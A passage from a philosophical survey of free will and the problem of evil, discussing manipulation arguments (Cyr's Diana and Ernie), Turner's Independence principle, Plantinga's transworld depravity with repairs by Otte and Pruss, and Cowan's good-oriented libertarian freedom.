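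A God who determines everything could have had Hitler choose rightly in exactly the same circumstances, and on compatibilist assumptions Hitler would have been just as free. A God with middle knowledge could not have done this if Hitler would in fact have chosen wrongly in those circumstances. Such a God had fewer alternatives, but he could still have created somebody else, so the difference does not excuse him altogether.

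The other difference is that a Molinist can say God often only permits the evil act, because he wants something else that he could not otherwise have. The comparison in the post assumes that the libertarian's God intends the act. Capes's argument about God's standing to blame relied on the same distinction. The charge therefore succeeds against Molinists who think that God wants every sin as a means to some good, but not against all Molinists.

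### Diana in an undetermined world

The argument about Molinism concerns God, but a human or semi-divine manipulator could also manipulate people whose choices are undetermined. Todd thought that manipulation cases make compatibilism harder to accept. Cyr (2020) argues in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* that they raise the same problem for libertarians.

Earlier writers tried to show this, but Cyr thinks they failed. In a story by Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers, a neurologist turns a painter named Jenny into the psychological twin of a computer hacker, and she steals a large sum from a bank. Libertarians can excuse Jenny by adding a condition about how a person acquired her values, as Mele does for Sally.

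In Roger Clarke's story, a mad scientist named Brown wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens. Whenever she chooses organic eggs, he erases her memory and has her choose again, until she picks the caged-hen eggs. If she has a one in ten chance of picking them each time, he has a 99% chance of success within 44 rounds. Cyr objects that Brown never influences Smith's values or desires, so her choice is still her own. A God without middle knowledge could use Brown's method on Ana, but he could not prevent wrongdoing with it, because she would already have chosen to keep the wallet in every round before the last.

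In Cyr's own story, Diana lives in an indeterministic universe and wants Ernie to perform a particular action when he is thirty. She designs his zygote so that, before he makes any morally significant decision, he will have the beliefs, desires and values she has chosen for him. These make it more likely that his life will follow her plan, but do not guarantee it. She also interferes secretly, as the producers do in the film *The Truman Show*. For example, she makes him ill just before a party where he would have met the love of his life, and that meeting would have made the planned action unthinkable for him. If he ever departs from the plan, she will destroy him at once. He never does, and at thirty he performs the action.

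Cyr then adds details to satisfy each kind of libertarian. To meet Kane's conditions, Ernie has sometimes had to choose between morality and his own interests. Nothing determined those choices in advance, and they shaped the character that led to his action. To meet O'Connor's, Ernie himself causes his intention to act, and the intention includes his reason for acting. Carl Ginet, a non-causal libertarian, holds that a decision is an uncaused mental act that feels to the agent like her own doing. He counts it as free if nothing determines it and the agent is rational and not acting under an irresistible compulsion. Ernie's decision can meet these conditions too, because Diana never tampers with his way of making decisions.

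If Ernie seems unfree, then all of these accounts give the wrong result. Neither this Ernie nor the original seems unfree to Cyr, but he argues that it would be hard to justify excusing one and blaming the other. If a libertarian excuses only the original Ernie, because only the new one could have done otherwise, that is the libertarian's existing objection to determinism, and Diana adds nothing to it. Cyr quotes Neal Tognazzini's remark that "manipulation is creepy", and if we are disturbed because Diana secretly uses Ernie, she does so in both stories.

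Cyr argues that Ernie has real alternatives even if Diana would destroy him for choosing differently, because he could still make the other choice, though he would not survive it. Cyr also argues that Diana can manipulate Ernie without guaranteeing what he does, because manipulators can take risks. Tognazzini agrees that libertarians would still worry about a manipulator who made an action only 99% probable. Cyr adds that the worry would remain at a much lower probability, because Ernie would still be at Diana's mercy.

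How much control Diana has depends on probabilities that Cyr doesn't specify. If Ernie is evenly torn in twenty choices that shape his character, her plan has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If it succeeds, she has been very lucky, and it is hard to believe that she is the source of what he does. If she raises the probability of each choice to 99.9%, she looks much more like a manipulator, but Ernie is then hardly torn at all, and little remains of the openness that Kane values. Her threat to destroy him doesn't increase her control, because he doesn't know about it and she never carries it out. She is like Black, who stands ready to make Jones shoot but never has to.

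Cyr's argument would be stronger if Diana had middle knowledge. She could choose a zygote and a series of situations in which she knew that Ernie would freely do everything she wanted, even if he was evenly torn each time. She would need neither luck nor threats, and he would still meet Kane's conditions as far as they concern determinism. So Cyr's case is a greater problem for Molinists than for libertarians who think that nobody could know what someone would freely do in a given situation. A Molinist can accept that Ernie is free, as Bergmann accepts that the donkey's owner is, but this is the libertarian equivalent of the hard-line reply. A Molinist who gives this reply can no longer cite the strangeness of being part of someone else's plan as a reason to reject compatibilism.

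### Lemos's defence of Kane

John Lemos defends Kane against manipulation stories by Haji and Cuypers and by Clarke, and against a related argument by Pereboom. He also holds that the features that protect Kane's account from manipulation help explain why compatibilists remain vulnerable to it. If Jenny's new values determine that she will rob the bank, she fails Kane's condition of ultimate responsibility because she did nothing to acquire them. If the values leave her torn about the robbery, she can be responsible for giving in, though not for the temptation. Smith can be responsible for buying the caged hens' eggs because Brown has only waited for her to choose them.

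Kane's followers can treat Cyr's Ernie in the same way. If his early choices were open, he played some part in making himself, and Diana had to depend on how those choices turned out. The original Ernie also made choices that shaped his character, but Diana had settled all of them before he was born. This difference is real, but a Kanean still has to accept that someone can be responsible for an action that another person planned from the start.

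Lemos also has to show that an open choice is more than luck. *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (Lemos 2017) explains the basics of Kane's view and defends it against two of libertarianism's best-known critics. *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* argues that if a person's decisions are only physical events, the indeterminism in them is a matter of luck. Lemos answers on Kane's behalf by adopting certain compatibilist principles, but the paper replies that these principles do not remove the luck and that adopting them brings back the problem of manipulation.

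The reply has some force because, as Cyr points out, Kane says that a torn person needs only "a compatibilist kind of control" over her two competing efforts. Diana could give Ernie both efforts and that control over them. Kane can answer that she would still not have settled which effort succeeds. But if nothing in Ernie settles it either, the critic will ask what Ernie contributes to the outcome that Diana did not.

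Even a coherent account might not be true of anyone. McCormick (2018) reviews Lemos's book *A Pragmatic Approach to Libertarian Free Will*. Lemos concedes that there is little empirical evidence for the freedom Kane describes, but argues that we should believe in it on moral grounds. McCormick thinks this argument is open to serious criticism.

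## If compatibilism is true, could God have made free people who never do wrong?

If compatibilism is true, God could settle everyone's choices, as in role D, so that people always freely did right. He seems not to need the good odds of role B or the middle knowledge of role C. Since the 1950s, critics of the free will defence have argued that a perfectly good God would have settled people's choices this way.

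### Mackie's question

Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, gives the usual form of the defence. A world whose creatures freely do some evil but more good is worth more than a world of near-automata who always do right because they cannot do otherwise. God can create free creatures, but if he determines them to do only what is right, they do not do it freely. So he could rule out moral evil only by ruling out moral good as well.

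Lewis (1993) reports that Plantinga distinguishes a defence from a theodicy, which claims to know in some detail why God permits evil. A defence aims only to show that God and evil can coexist, so a defender may appeal to reasons that God might have, whether or not he actually has them. But the defender cannot just point out that evil is sometimes useful. In Turner's comparison, a doctor may have to cause the pain of a vaccination to prolong a life, but God could protect the patient without the needle. The defender therefore has to argue that even an all-powerful being might be unable to have free creatures without wrongdoing.

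Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, thought that God could clearly have made free people who never do wrong. He allowed that a theist might justify pain as a necessary part of higher goods, such as sympathy and heroism. But cruelty and cowardice are evils of the same higher order, and the theist has to explain those by appealing to a still higher good, freedom. So Mackie asked why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. He argued that since a person can freely choose the good on one occasion, or on several, it cannot be impossible for her to do so on every occasion. God therefore did not have to choose between making automata and making free people who sometimes go wrong.

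Antony Flew raised the objection in the same year and tied it to determinism. In passages that Plantinga quotes, Flew argues that when we say someone could have helped doing something, we mean that he had the strength, intelligence and knowledge to act differently if he had chosen to, not that his action had no cause. On this view, a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determine it, and God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chose to do right.

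Mackie's argument does not mention laws of nature, and without them, the possibility that free people always do right does not show that God could ensure it. A fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, but someone who tosses it fairly cannot make sure that it does. Plantinga draws a similar distinction between two things Mackie might mean. It is consistent to suppose that God creates free people and that they always do right, but Plantinga thinks it is inconsistent to suppose that God creates free people and *brings it about* that they always freely do right. If he is right, it is up to free people whether their world contains wrongdoing.

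A compatibilist sees nothing inconsistent in the second supposition, provided that God brings it about in the right way. According to *Freedom, Evil and Farrer*, Mackie relied on this in his last book, *The Miracle of Theism*. He conceded that God could not make people freely choose the good, but argued that because determinism and freedom are compatible, God could have made beings, human or not, such that they would always freely choose it. If God forced Ana to return every wallet she found, she would not be free. On Mackie's view, God could instead create an Ana whose own character and reasoning would always lead her to return them.

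### The objection in three premises

Cain (2004), in *Free will and the problem of evil*, sets out the objection formally. In words, it has three premises:

1. Determinism is compatible with the existence of creatures who exercise free will.
2. If so, determinism and free will are also compatible with nobody's ever misusing that freedom.
3. If all three are compatible, then God, if he exists, had the power to ensure that all three held.

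It follows that, if God exists, he had the power to ensure that there were free creatures who never did wrong. The free will defender contradicts this by saying that God exists and did not have this power. Cain says that "free will" here can mean the kind that ordinary adults exercise over a whole life, facing temptation, divided loyalties and incomplete knowledge. The critic therefore cannot refute the defence by describing a creature who makes one trivial free choice and then dies.

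Someone who accepts a deep-self theory like Frankfurt's has to grant every premise. Determining causes can produce the harmony of desires that Frankfurt requires, and none of those desires has to be bad. God would only have to choose laws and an initial state of the world that lead everyone to have good desires, endorse them and act on them. People could still be tempted. For example, Ana could want the two hundred euros, want her concern for the owner to prevail, and always find that it did. By Wolf's 1980 standard, people whom God determined to do wrong would not do it freely, so God could not justify allowing wrongdoing by appealing to their freedom.

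Plantinga rejects the first premise. He finds it "altogether paradoxical" to say that a man whose every action is causally determined sometimes acts freely. He also thinks the defender doesn't need to win this argument, because the defender can let Flew have the word "free" and use another. Plantinga calls an action *unfettered* if it is free in Flew's sense and also undetermined. The defender can then claim that a world with both good and evil unfettered actions is better than a world in which people perform only good, fettered ones. Plantinga concludes that Flew's objection is merely verbal.

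This goes too far, because the new word turns a disagreement about freedom into one about value. According to a compatibilist, people in the fettered world deliberate, resist temptation, love one another and deserve credit for what they do, so the defender has to say what the unfettered world adds that could be worth its murders and thefts. Mackie had already asked what merit there could be in choices not determined by the agent's own nature, which seemed to him merely random. *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1985) restates the libertarian's answer that if God wants people to do right freely, with wrongdoing as a real option, he has to let them decide which they do. This explains why God could not have had unfettered choices without the risk of wrongdoing, but it doesn't explain why he should want them so much.

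### Gold without atomic number 79

Cain tries to block the objection without refuting the usual arguments for compatibilism. He asks what "compatible" must mean if we are to infer anything about God's power from the fact that two things are compatible.

Gold is the element with atomic number 79. Nobody could learn this by thinking about the meaning of the word "gold", and early chemists who knew that gold had some atomic number did not yet know which. The claims that Cain's wedding ring contains gold and that it contains no element with atomic number 79 do not contradict each other by their meaning alone, so they are *conceptually* compatible. For those chemists the claims were also *epistemically* compatible, because their evidence did not rule out that both were true. But having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold, so the claims are not *metaphysically* compatible, and not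 even God could make a ring that satisfied both.

If God can do only what is metaphysically possible, the third premise is plausible only when "compatible" means metaphysically compatible. Cain grants that the premise has some force on that reading. The critic therefore has to show that free will and determinism are metaphysically compatible, and Cain argues that the usual arguments for compatibilism do not show this.

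One argument for compatibilism starts from ordinary examples. We can point to people making free choices, and we would still call these choices free if scientists discovered that determinism was true. Cain compares this with pointing to some dogs and arguing that they would still be dogs if we discovered that no organism has more than one cell. Perhaps we would go on calling them dogs. It does not follow that there could be a dog in a world without multicellular organisms, because having many cells is part of a dog's nature.

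Other compatibilists analyse the concept of a free choice, for example as a choice that properly expresses the agent's character, and find no contradiction in supposing that such a choice is determined. Cain replies that something can be impossible even if its description contains no contradiction. A bachelor is an unmarried man, and the words "there are unmarried men but no organisms with more than one cell" are not contradictory, yet such men could not exist. Frankfurt's theory is open to the same reply. Even if he correctly describes what makes a choice free, it may be part of the nature of choosing that nothing determines a choice.

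Cain treats Frankfurt's example of Black and Jones in the same way. Suppose a magnet passes over iron filings, and a device stands by in case the magnet loses its power. If the device would restore the magnetism, it guarantees that the magnet attracts the filings. If it would instead push the filings along the same paths by some other means, it doesn't guarantee this, although the movements would look identical. Similarly, a device that moved the atoms in Jones's brain exactly as they move when he chooses might not produce a choice. That depends on whether choosing requires Jones to use a particular power, and on whether the device can make him use it with a guaranteed result. If the power can always result in either of two choices, no device could guarantee which one he makes.

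Some choices seem to have a predetermined outcome. If someone offered Cain a few pennies to maim himself, he would certainly refuse. But a certain outcome does not show that everything leading up to it is determined. A dropped cat will certainly hit the ground, even if some of its movements on the way down are undetermined. Cain thinks that even if God could guarantee the results of easy choices, God might be unable to do so for the difficult choices he wants people to face.

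Cain's argument depends on the assumption that choice is a natural kind like gold or lightning, whose nature we might have to discover. A compatibilist could object that choosing is more like voting, which people can do with paper, pebbles or raised hands because all that matters is the part it plays in their lives. Cain considers a related objection. Even if choice turns out to be essentially undetermined, there could be beings who instead did what he calls "detchoice", which was fully determined but played the same part in their lives. God could have created them instead and determined them always to detchoose the good. Cain answers that detchoice would lack something libertarians value, the power to help settle which of several open futures becomes real.

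A libertarian can give this answer, but it leaves Cain in the same position as Plantinga with his unfettered actions, because the defence again depends on how valuable open futures are. Cain's argument is therefore more useful against a critic who claims to have proved a contradiction than to a theist who already believes that determined choices are free. Such a theist believes that free, determined people are metaphysically possible, and so has to accept that God could have created them.

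Cain also suggests a religious argument for incompatibilism, modelled on Saul Kripke's example of cats. We might have discovered that the things we call cats were demons, but now that we know they are animals, we can say that nothing could be a cat without being an animal. Many believers hold that God justly punishes some people for how they have used their wills. Cain assumes that this would be unjust if outside events and pure chance together completely determined how they used them. If both claims are true, a developed human will must have a power that neither outside events nor chance fully controls, and anything without that power would not be a human will. Theological determinists who believe in divine punishment will reject Cain's assumption about justice. The last step is also doubtful, because a feature that all human wills share need not be essential to them. Every cat so far has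 been born near the Earth, but one born on a distant planet would still be a cat.

### Turner's Independence principle

Turner's reply is meant for compatibilists. He accepts that God could create a deterministic world with free people in it, and that there could be a deterministic world in which everyone freely did right. But he denies that God could create such a world *in order to* have everyone freely do right.

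In Turner's version of Diana's story, she designs Betty to rob a bank, and an undesigned duplicate of Betty robs one in just the same way. Turner thinks a compatibilist may hold that only the duplicate acts freely, because Diana has already made Betty's decisions for her. According to his Independence principle, a person does not act freely if someone else arranged things so as to determine that very action, knew that the arrangement would determine it, and made the arrangement in order to bring the action about.

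Suppose God surveys every combination of laws and initial states of the world and finds one in which everybody always does right. If he creates that world for that reason, he knowingly and intentionally arranges for people to be determined to do right. By Independence, none of them does right freely. He could create the same world for some other reason, such as the elegance of its laws, and its inhabitants would then be free. But for all we know, Turner says, God has no other good reason to create it, in which case he has to allow some evil if he wants free people.

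Oddly, this implies that two worlds could be identical in every detail, with the same people resisting the same temptations, and whether those people were free would depend on what God had found attractive about their world. Turner can reply that a manipulator's purpose already made that sort of difference between Betty and her duplicate. But a compatibilist who finds it hard to believe that God's purpose could make this difference to a whole world may begin to doubt that the manipulator's purpose made it in Betty's case.

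The principle also seems to prevent God from taking care of anyone. If he may not consider how people will behave when he chooses a world, he might choose one in which they torture babies for sport. Turner's solution is to let God work with probabilities. Peter van Inwagen has suggested that God could decree "Let there be a cat or a mouse" and leave open which appears. If so, Turner thinks, God could presumably also make the cat 75% likely and the mouse 25% likely.

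Turner shows how God could create a deterministic world in this way by using the Bohmian interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, the physical world consists of particles, which always have exact positions, and a wavefunction, which determines how they move. Nothing happens by chance, so anyone who knew the wavefunction and every particle's position at one time could calculate the whole future. Someone who knew the wavefunction but only the odds of each arrangement of particles could calculate only the odds of each future.

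A sloping board studded with pegs is similar, since where a ball ends up depends entirely on where it starts. A person who cannot choose the starting point can still choose a board on which most starting points lead to a good finish. On Turner's account, God chooses the wavefunction and leaves the first arrangement of the particles to chance, with probabilities that follow the usual rule of quantum mechanics. He can compare wavefunctions by how good a world each is likely to produce and choose the most promising one. When Ana returns the wallet in the resulting world, the laws and the first arrangement determine that she does, but God did not pick that arrangement to get her to do it. So her being free is consistent with Independence.

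### The atheist's two answers

Turner imagines an atheist objecting that God would know how the chance would turn out. Many wavefunctions give some probability, however small, to a world in which everybody always does right, and God could look for one that would in fact produce such a world if he decreed it. Turner replies that God would then be creating the world in order to get people to do right, so by Independence they would again be unfree. He adds that perhaps every decree that could have produced a perfect world would in fact have produced an imperfect one. This would be extremely unlikely if there are very many such decrees, but the defence only requires that it be possible.

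The atheist can also ask why God does not step in later. Suppose Herman is about to commit a terrible crime. God could move one particle slightly so that Herman refrains. Herman would not refrain freely, but everyone else would stay free. However, the moved particle will affect the rest of history, and if God chooses where to move it because of how well other people will behave as a result, those people become unfree too. So he must leave the choice among suitable movements to chance, and someone who would have done right may then do wrong. God can intervene again, but with the same risk. Turner argues that possibly no series of interventions would end in a world where some people are free and nobody does wrong.

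The defence is weak where it has God use probabilities. Suppose Diana has a thousand zygotes, and 999 of them would grow into people whom the laws determine to rob a bank. She wants a robbery, so she picks one at random. She does not know that her choice will produce a robber, so Independence gives no reason to think the robber unfree. Yet anyone who excuses Betty will probably want to excuse this robber too. Turner presents Independence as the minimum that such a compatibilist will accept, so he could add that raising the odds too far also removes freedom. But then God could not raise the odds of good behaviour very far, and the original complaint about his care for people would apply again.

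Cyr rejects Independence, arguing that a designed person has as much control as an undesigned one. He also points out that the principle does not explain why a person like Betty is unfree. Turner does not try to prove the principle, and thinks that a defence needs only a position that is not obviously hopeless. Cain's distinction between epistemic and metaphysical possibility raises a problem for this view. If Independence is false, it is presumably false in every possible world, just as no possible gold lacks atomic number 79. It would then be only epistemically possible, meaning that it might be true for all anyone knows, and that would not help the defender.

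Bishop doubts that an all-knowing creator could leave the matter to chance. God could not choose a deterministic world completely blindly, because he might get one in which no agents ever evolved. If he instead chose at random among only the worlds containing free agents, he would still have to bring the chosen world into existence, knowing everything its people would choose. Some of these worlds are also much better than others, so his goodness would lead him to prefer the better ones, and the choice would no longer be random. Bishop is concerned with love that God has contrived, but the same difficulty applies to any choice that has to be independent of God's plans.

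Turner's model escapes part of this worry. The decree of van Inwagen's God itself results in a cat or a mouse, rather than God first learning that the dice have come up "cat" and then creating the cat. So God need never know the result while he can still reject it. This works if nobody, not even God, can know beforehand how a chancy decree would turn out. If God does know, he can respect Independence only by ignoring what he knows. He would have to issue a decree because of its good odds while knowing it would end in atrocities, which is hard to reconcile with perfect goodness.

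Theological determinists cannot use Turner's defence either. If God's decrees settle everything that happens, he cannot have left the first arrangement of the particles to chance. The defence is for theists who believe that natural causes determine our choices but that God did not select those choices.

### Theodicies for determinists

Byerly (2017), in *Free Will Theodicies for Theological Determinists*, leaves open whether God settles people's choices. He uses "theological determinist" more broadly than usual, to mean any theist who thinks that causes determine every free action. He argues that such a theist can adapt three well-known libertarian accounts of why God permits evil, but he does not claim that the adapted versions are always as plausible as the originals.

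The simplest theodicy to adapt is John Hick's. He argued that God permits hardship and danger because people need them to develop good characters, and that virtues people develop by making right decisions under challenge and temptation are worth more than virtues God creates ready-made. A determinist can agree if she holds that these decisions are free although determined, and that a virtue is still worth more for having been hard to acquire even though God could have settled the struggle in advance. Byerly extends the account to some moral evil, since people can learn to forgive only if somebody has wronged them, and to be contrite only if they have done wrong.

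But people often respond to hardship with cowardice or cruelty, and a God who could determine their responses could have ensured that they responded well. Byerly answers that this part of Hick's account was meant to explain only the hardships that make good responses possible, not the bad responses. That is a fair reading of Hick, but the determinist must still answer Mackie's original question. Mackie thought that any account of this kind fails because cruelty and cowardice are as important as the virtues that hardship is supposed to produce. Unlike the determinist, Hick can add that God cannot determine free responses.

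Bishop makes a similar point about a proposal by Martin Davies. Davies suggested that one valuable virtue, a combination of courage and forgivingness, can exist only if some people rightly expect others to hurt them for doing good. Bishop accepts that this might justify the wrongs that bring out this virtue, but not the many that do not.

Byerly's second adaptation concerns knowledge. Richard Swinburne argued that people have significant control over whether they harm each other only if they know what their actions will do. Someone who does not know that cyanide kills cannot decide to poison a rival with it. If God told people such things directly, they would be so aware of his presence that they would no longer have a reason to do wrong, so they must learn from past cases instead. The first poisoner could not have learned from earlier murders, so he must have learned from accidental deaths.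 Swinburne concluded that God has to permit natural evil if people are to have this control.

To use this argument, the determinist must assume that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing, which most compatibilists accept anyway, and that a free action requires some reason to do wrong instead. Byerly then applies the argument to moral evil. People can knowingly influence each other's characters only if they have seen people corrupt one another. They can knowingly decide to be compassionate rather than contemptuous only if they have seen what contempt leads to. And past murders may give a poisoner better evidence that his own attempt will succeed, which makes his choice more serious. Byerly considers this last suggestion weak because it gives only a reason God might have.

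A determinist has more reason to doubt Swinburne's argument than Byerly allows. Wolf would reject the assumption that free action requires a reason to do wrong. It is also unclear why people could learn about dangers only from accidents or a divine voice. A God who sets up the causes of everything people believe could let them grow up with a correct fear of cyanide, just as some animals seem to fear snakes without having been bitten. People would not need to know where the fear came from, so they need not feel that God was watching.

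Byerly's other two adaptations start from Plantinga, who supposed that truths about what people would freely do might have left God unable to bring about a good enough world without moral evil. A determinist could accept that there are such truths and that God has no control over them, while holding that the choices they describe are determined. Byerly calls this compatibilist Molinism. He finds some support for it in an argument against libertarian Molinists that is similar to Climenhaga and Rubio's. A compatibilist can accept the conclusion of Byerly's argument.

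This view needs a reason why God cannot control the truths about what people would do. A libertarian can say that nothing outside Ana settles what she does. Byerly replies that a truth about what she *would* do is not a truth about what she actually does, so it is unclear why libertarianism should put it beyond God's control. Even if he is right, the compatibilist has a separate problem. If the laws of nature and Ana's circumstances determine that she would keep the wallet, a God who chose the laws could have chosen others under which she would return it. The compatibilist Molinist has to say that something God did not choose also helps to determine Ana's choice.

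Byerly's last proposal does not rely on these truths. Perhaps it follows from human nature that people cannot build complex societies, in which they can do great things together, without some of them doing wrong along the way. If this is a necessary truth, God could no more have made such societies without wrongdoing than gold with a different atomic number. The theist can then hold that God controls everything that could have been otherwise. In Cain's terms, this theist denies that if free people are possible in a deterministic world, a world where such people never do wrong must also be possible, at least when freedom includes what whole societies do together.

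Byerly points out that wrongdoing has accompanied every known society of this sort. He thinks that conceiving of something is weak evidence that it is possible, so the ease with which we can conceive of a society that developed without wrongdoing shows little. Cain's ring example supports this, since an early chemist could easily have conceived of gold with another atomic number. Theists who believe in the fall say instead that the first human beings began without such a flaw and passed it on by sinning. Byerly thinks this view either implies that God punishes people for what their ancestors did or leaves it mysterious how the flaw spread.

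The historical evidence shows what human societies have been like, but not that they had to be that way. In a deterministic world, they also all come from a single first state, so they are hardly independent tests of what human nature permits. Mackie's later argument was also about beings who might not be human. Even if people like Ana cannot build a city without some of them stealing wallets, God could have created other beings who can, unless every creature capable of living in a city has the same flaw. Byerly suspects that they all do, because our only evidence about such creatures comes from humans, and he sees no special reason to think that we are worse than the rest.

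## If libertarianism is true, could God still have removed the risk?

Libertarians can reject the proposal that God should have settled everyone's choices, because choices he settled would not be free. This does not fully answer Mackie. A world in which everyone does right without anything determining their choices is still possible, and Mackie assumed that an all-powerful God could bring about any possible world.

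### Why God could not have just any world

Plantinga (1977), in *God, Freedom, and Evil*, points out that Leibniz and Mackie both assumed God could have made any possible world actual. Leibniz inferred that our world must be the best possible one, since a good God would have chosen the best. Mackie thought our world obviously isn't the best, and inferred that there is no such God. Plantinga rejects the assumption. By a possible world he means a way things could have been, complete in every detail. God creates people and planets, but which world becomes actual depends partly on what those people then do.

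Plantinga's example is Paul, a hunter who brings an aardvark home from Australia and grows so fond of it that he refuses to sell it for $500. If he would have been free to accept or refuse $700, there is a possible world in which he accepts and another, exactly like it up to that moment, in which he refuses. God can bring about either world only by arranging the offer and leaving the answer to Paul, so if Paul would accept, God cannot bring about the world in which he refuses, and vice versa. Flint's distinction between possible and feasible worlds is based on the same idea. Mackie therefore needs to show that at least one world of free people who never do wrong is feasible, and Plantinga argues that there might not be a feasible one.

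### Two people and two wallets

Suppose that God could create only Ana and Ben, and that he could give them a free choice between right and wrong in only two situations: finding a wallet on a quiet morning, or finding one on the evening their rent is due.

If Ana would return a wallet she found in the morning but keep one she found in the evening, God can let her find one in the morning and never tempt her again. She then does right freely, and nobody does wrong. But suppose she would keep the first wallet she found, whether in the morning or in the evening. She could still have a blameless life by returning a wallet in the morning, in the evening, or on both occasions. God cannot bring about any of these lives, because each requires her to return the first wallet she finds, and she would keep it. Even if she would return an evening wallet after returning one that morning, God could not bring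 this about, because she would keep the morning wallet.

Plantinga calls this condition transworld depravity. Roughly, a person has it if God could not bring about any possible world in which she is free to do wrong but never does, because she would do something wrong if he tried. Ana can have the condition without a corrupt character that forces her to keep what she finds. She could return every wallet, but it happens to be true that she would not. If Ben has the condition too, God must either do without free moral choices or accept some wrongdoing.

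There are sixteen possible combinations of what the two people would do, since each could do right or wrong with a first wallet in the morning and with a first wallet in the evening. In fifteen of them, God could have at least one person who freely does right and nobody who does wrong, and in nine he could have two such people. With ten people and ten situations there are about 10^30 combinations, and only one leaves God with no such option. Such bad luck would be a poor explanation of why God actually permits evil, but Plantinga's defence requires only that it be possible.

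### Otte's repairs

*Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds* (Otte 2009) showed that Plantinga's original definition of transworld depravity could not be true of everyone. The definition concerned what a person would do if God did everything he does in a world where she never goes wrong, including what he does after her choice. Otte imagines that Adam's only free choice is whether to kill himself. He decides not to, and God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. If God did all of that, Adam could not have killed himself, so Adam cannot meet the definition. Plantinga accepted the criticism in 2009.

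Otte's repaired definition covers only the history of the blameless world up to the moment of choice. It leaves out anything that depends on the choice, such as a prophecy to the angels about what Adam will do. It also includes what other people have done so far. Otherwise, Abel would escape depravity merely because Adam had killed himself before having children.

Otte explains that if Ana had transworld depravity, God could not let her do right for years and end the world just before her first wrong choice. If she would do right at her first opportunity, God could end the world immediately afterwards, and she would have lived a blameless life. So someone with the condition must go wrong at her first opportunity. If everybody has it, everyone who has ever been free to choose between right and wrong chose wrongly the first time. It is hard to believe that every child who has left a sister's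 toy alone had already made a wrong choice, but Plantinga claims only that universal transworld depravity is possible, not that it is true.

Otte suggests a weaker hypothesis that would serve the defence equally well. God could not bring about a world without wrongdoing if, whatever he tried, someone would do wrong the first time anyone chose freely. Ben could then do right whenever Ana chose before him, as long as he would do wrong if he chose first.

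Otte admits that he has not proved this hypothesis possible, and says only that we cannot rule it out. In *Transworld sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne (1998) had similarly held that we are no better placed to call universal transworld depravity possible than impossible. As Cain's example of gold showed, a hypothesis that we cannot rule out may still be impossible.

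### The apple and the jig

In *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, Pruss (2012) argues that universal transworld depravity is impossible if there are truths about what free people would do. In his example, Eve has one free choice, between eating an apple and dancing a jig, and God can forbid either. She likes both, has some desire to obey God, and has no desire to disobey him for its own sake.

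If Eve would dance a jig rather than eat the apple when the apple was forbidden, God can forbid the apple, and she will freely obey. If she would eat the apple even then, she would surely also eat it if God allowed the apple and forbade the jig, because she would have the same reasons to eat it and one less reason not to. So God can forbid the jig instead. Either way, she does right although she is free to do wrong. If there are many people, God can choose a prohibition to suit each of them.

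The argument relies on the principle that someone who would freely choose an option would still choose it if the reasons for it were at least as strong and the reasons against it no stronger. Pruss uses Plantinga's example of an official who accepted a $35,000 bribe and would also have accepted $36,000. Speak (2015) replies in *Domination and the Free Will Defense* that a free will defender can reasonably reject the principle. Pruss thinks rejecting it makes free choices hard to understand. For example, if Eve would eat the forbidden apple but refuse the permitted one, she can hardly be eating it because it tastes good.

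Pruss also proposes a weaker principle, that Eve would *probably* make the same choice. This is harder to reject, but it does not refute Plantinga, who needs only a possibility. It does show that the sixteen combinations of choices above need not be equally likely, since what a person would do in one situation can be good evidence of what she would do in another.

Michael Bergmann objects that God might want people to do right because it is right, whereas Eve eats the apple because it is delicious. Pruss replies that God could make her someone who acts on every good reason she has, so that duty would be one of her reasons. But if she would have eaten the apple even if God had forbidden it, she is still willing to disobey him, and he has only avoided giving the order she would break. This is role C again, except that God chooses the rules as well as the circumstances, and it prevents wrong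 acts without making anyone less willing to commit them.

### A defence without such truths

According to Pruss, Adams's *Middle knowledge and the problem of evil* (1977) uses his denial of middle knowledge to defend God, on the grounds that God could not have known before creating people which of them would do wrong. Lewis's *Evil for freedom's sake?* (1993) compares the God of such a defence to a gambler who made a wise bet and lost. Lewis thinks this picture is unorthodox, because God would have known all along how the bet he was going to make would turn out. A defender can answer that this knowledge depends on God's having made the bet, so he could not have used it to decide whether to bet.

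Pruss (2002), in *A New Free Will Defense*, gives another defence that does not mention what anyone would do. Suppose God's goodness made it impossible for him to create anyone who does wrong. Many theists believe that a person God creates could not have existed without being created by him. If so, God would have made Ana in any world where she existed, and since he would never make a wrongdoer, she could not possibly do wrong. Neither she nor any other creature would then be free to do wrong, so God could not create anyone who was free to choose between right and wrong. Pruss thinks the greatest conceivable being must be able to create such people, and concludes that God's goodness does not rule out creating wrongdoers.

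The argument is simpler than Plantinga's and avoids the dispute about middle knowledge. But its conclusion is quite weak, because it shows that God could create somebody who does wrong but not why he would permit so much wrongdoing. It also depends on the premise that the freedom to do wrong is valuable enough that God must be able to create it.

### Free to choose among goods

Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, argues that God could have given people a kind of libertarian freedom that carries no risk of wrongdoing. He calls it good-oriented libertarian freedom. People have it if they meet four conditions:

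1. They understand what it means to do something morally evil.
2. They always find the thought of doing such things repugnant.
3. As a result, they never want to do them and always prefer what is good and right.
4. They exercise libertarian freedom by choosing among several good options.

If Ana were like this, she might take the wallet to the owner's door, post it, or hand it to the police. Nothing would determine which she did, but she would never want to keep it. Transworld depravity is then no obstacle, because the truths about what Ana would freely do are all about which good option she would choose. God does not need to know these truths to be sure that she will not steal.

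Peter Geach had already argued against the free will defence that God could have limited people to good alternatives. Cowan suggests that Geach may have had in mind people who never think of evil acts. Cowan adds the first condition because someone who knows that returning a wallet is right presumably also knows that keeping it would be wrong.

Cohen (2025), in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, describes a similar freedom, which he calls morally innocent. In his example, someone with a spare ticket to a rugby match can give it to either of two friends, and neither choice is obligatory or wrong. Such choices can also be momentous. Lewis imagines a splendid painting that has slowly been covered in dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Whoever decides whether to clean it must destroy something of value, but neither decision is evil.

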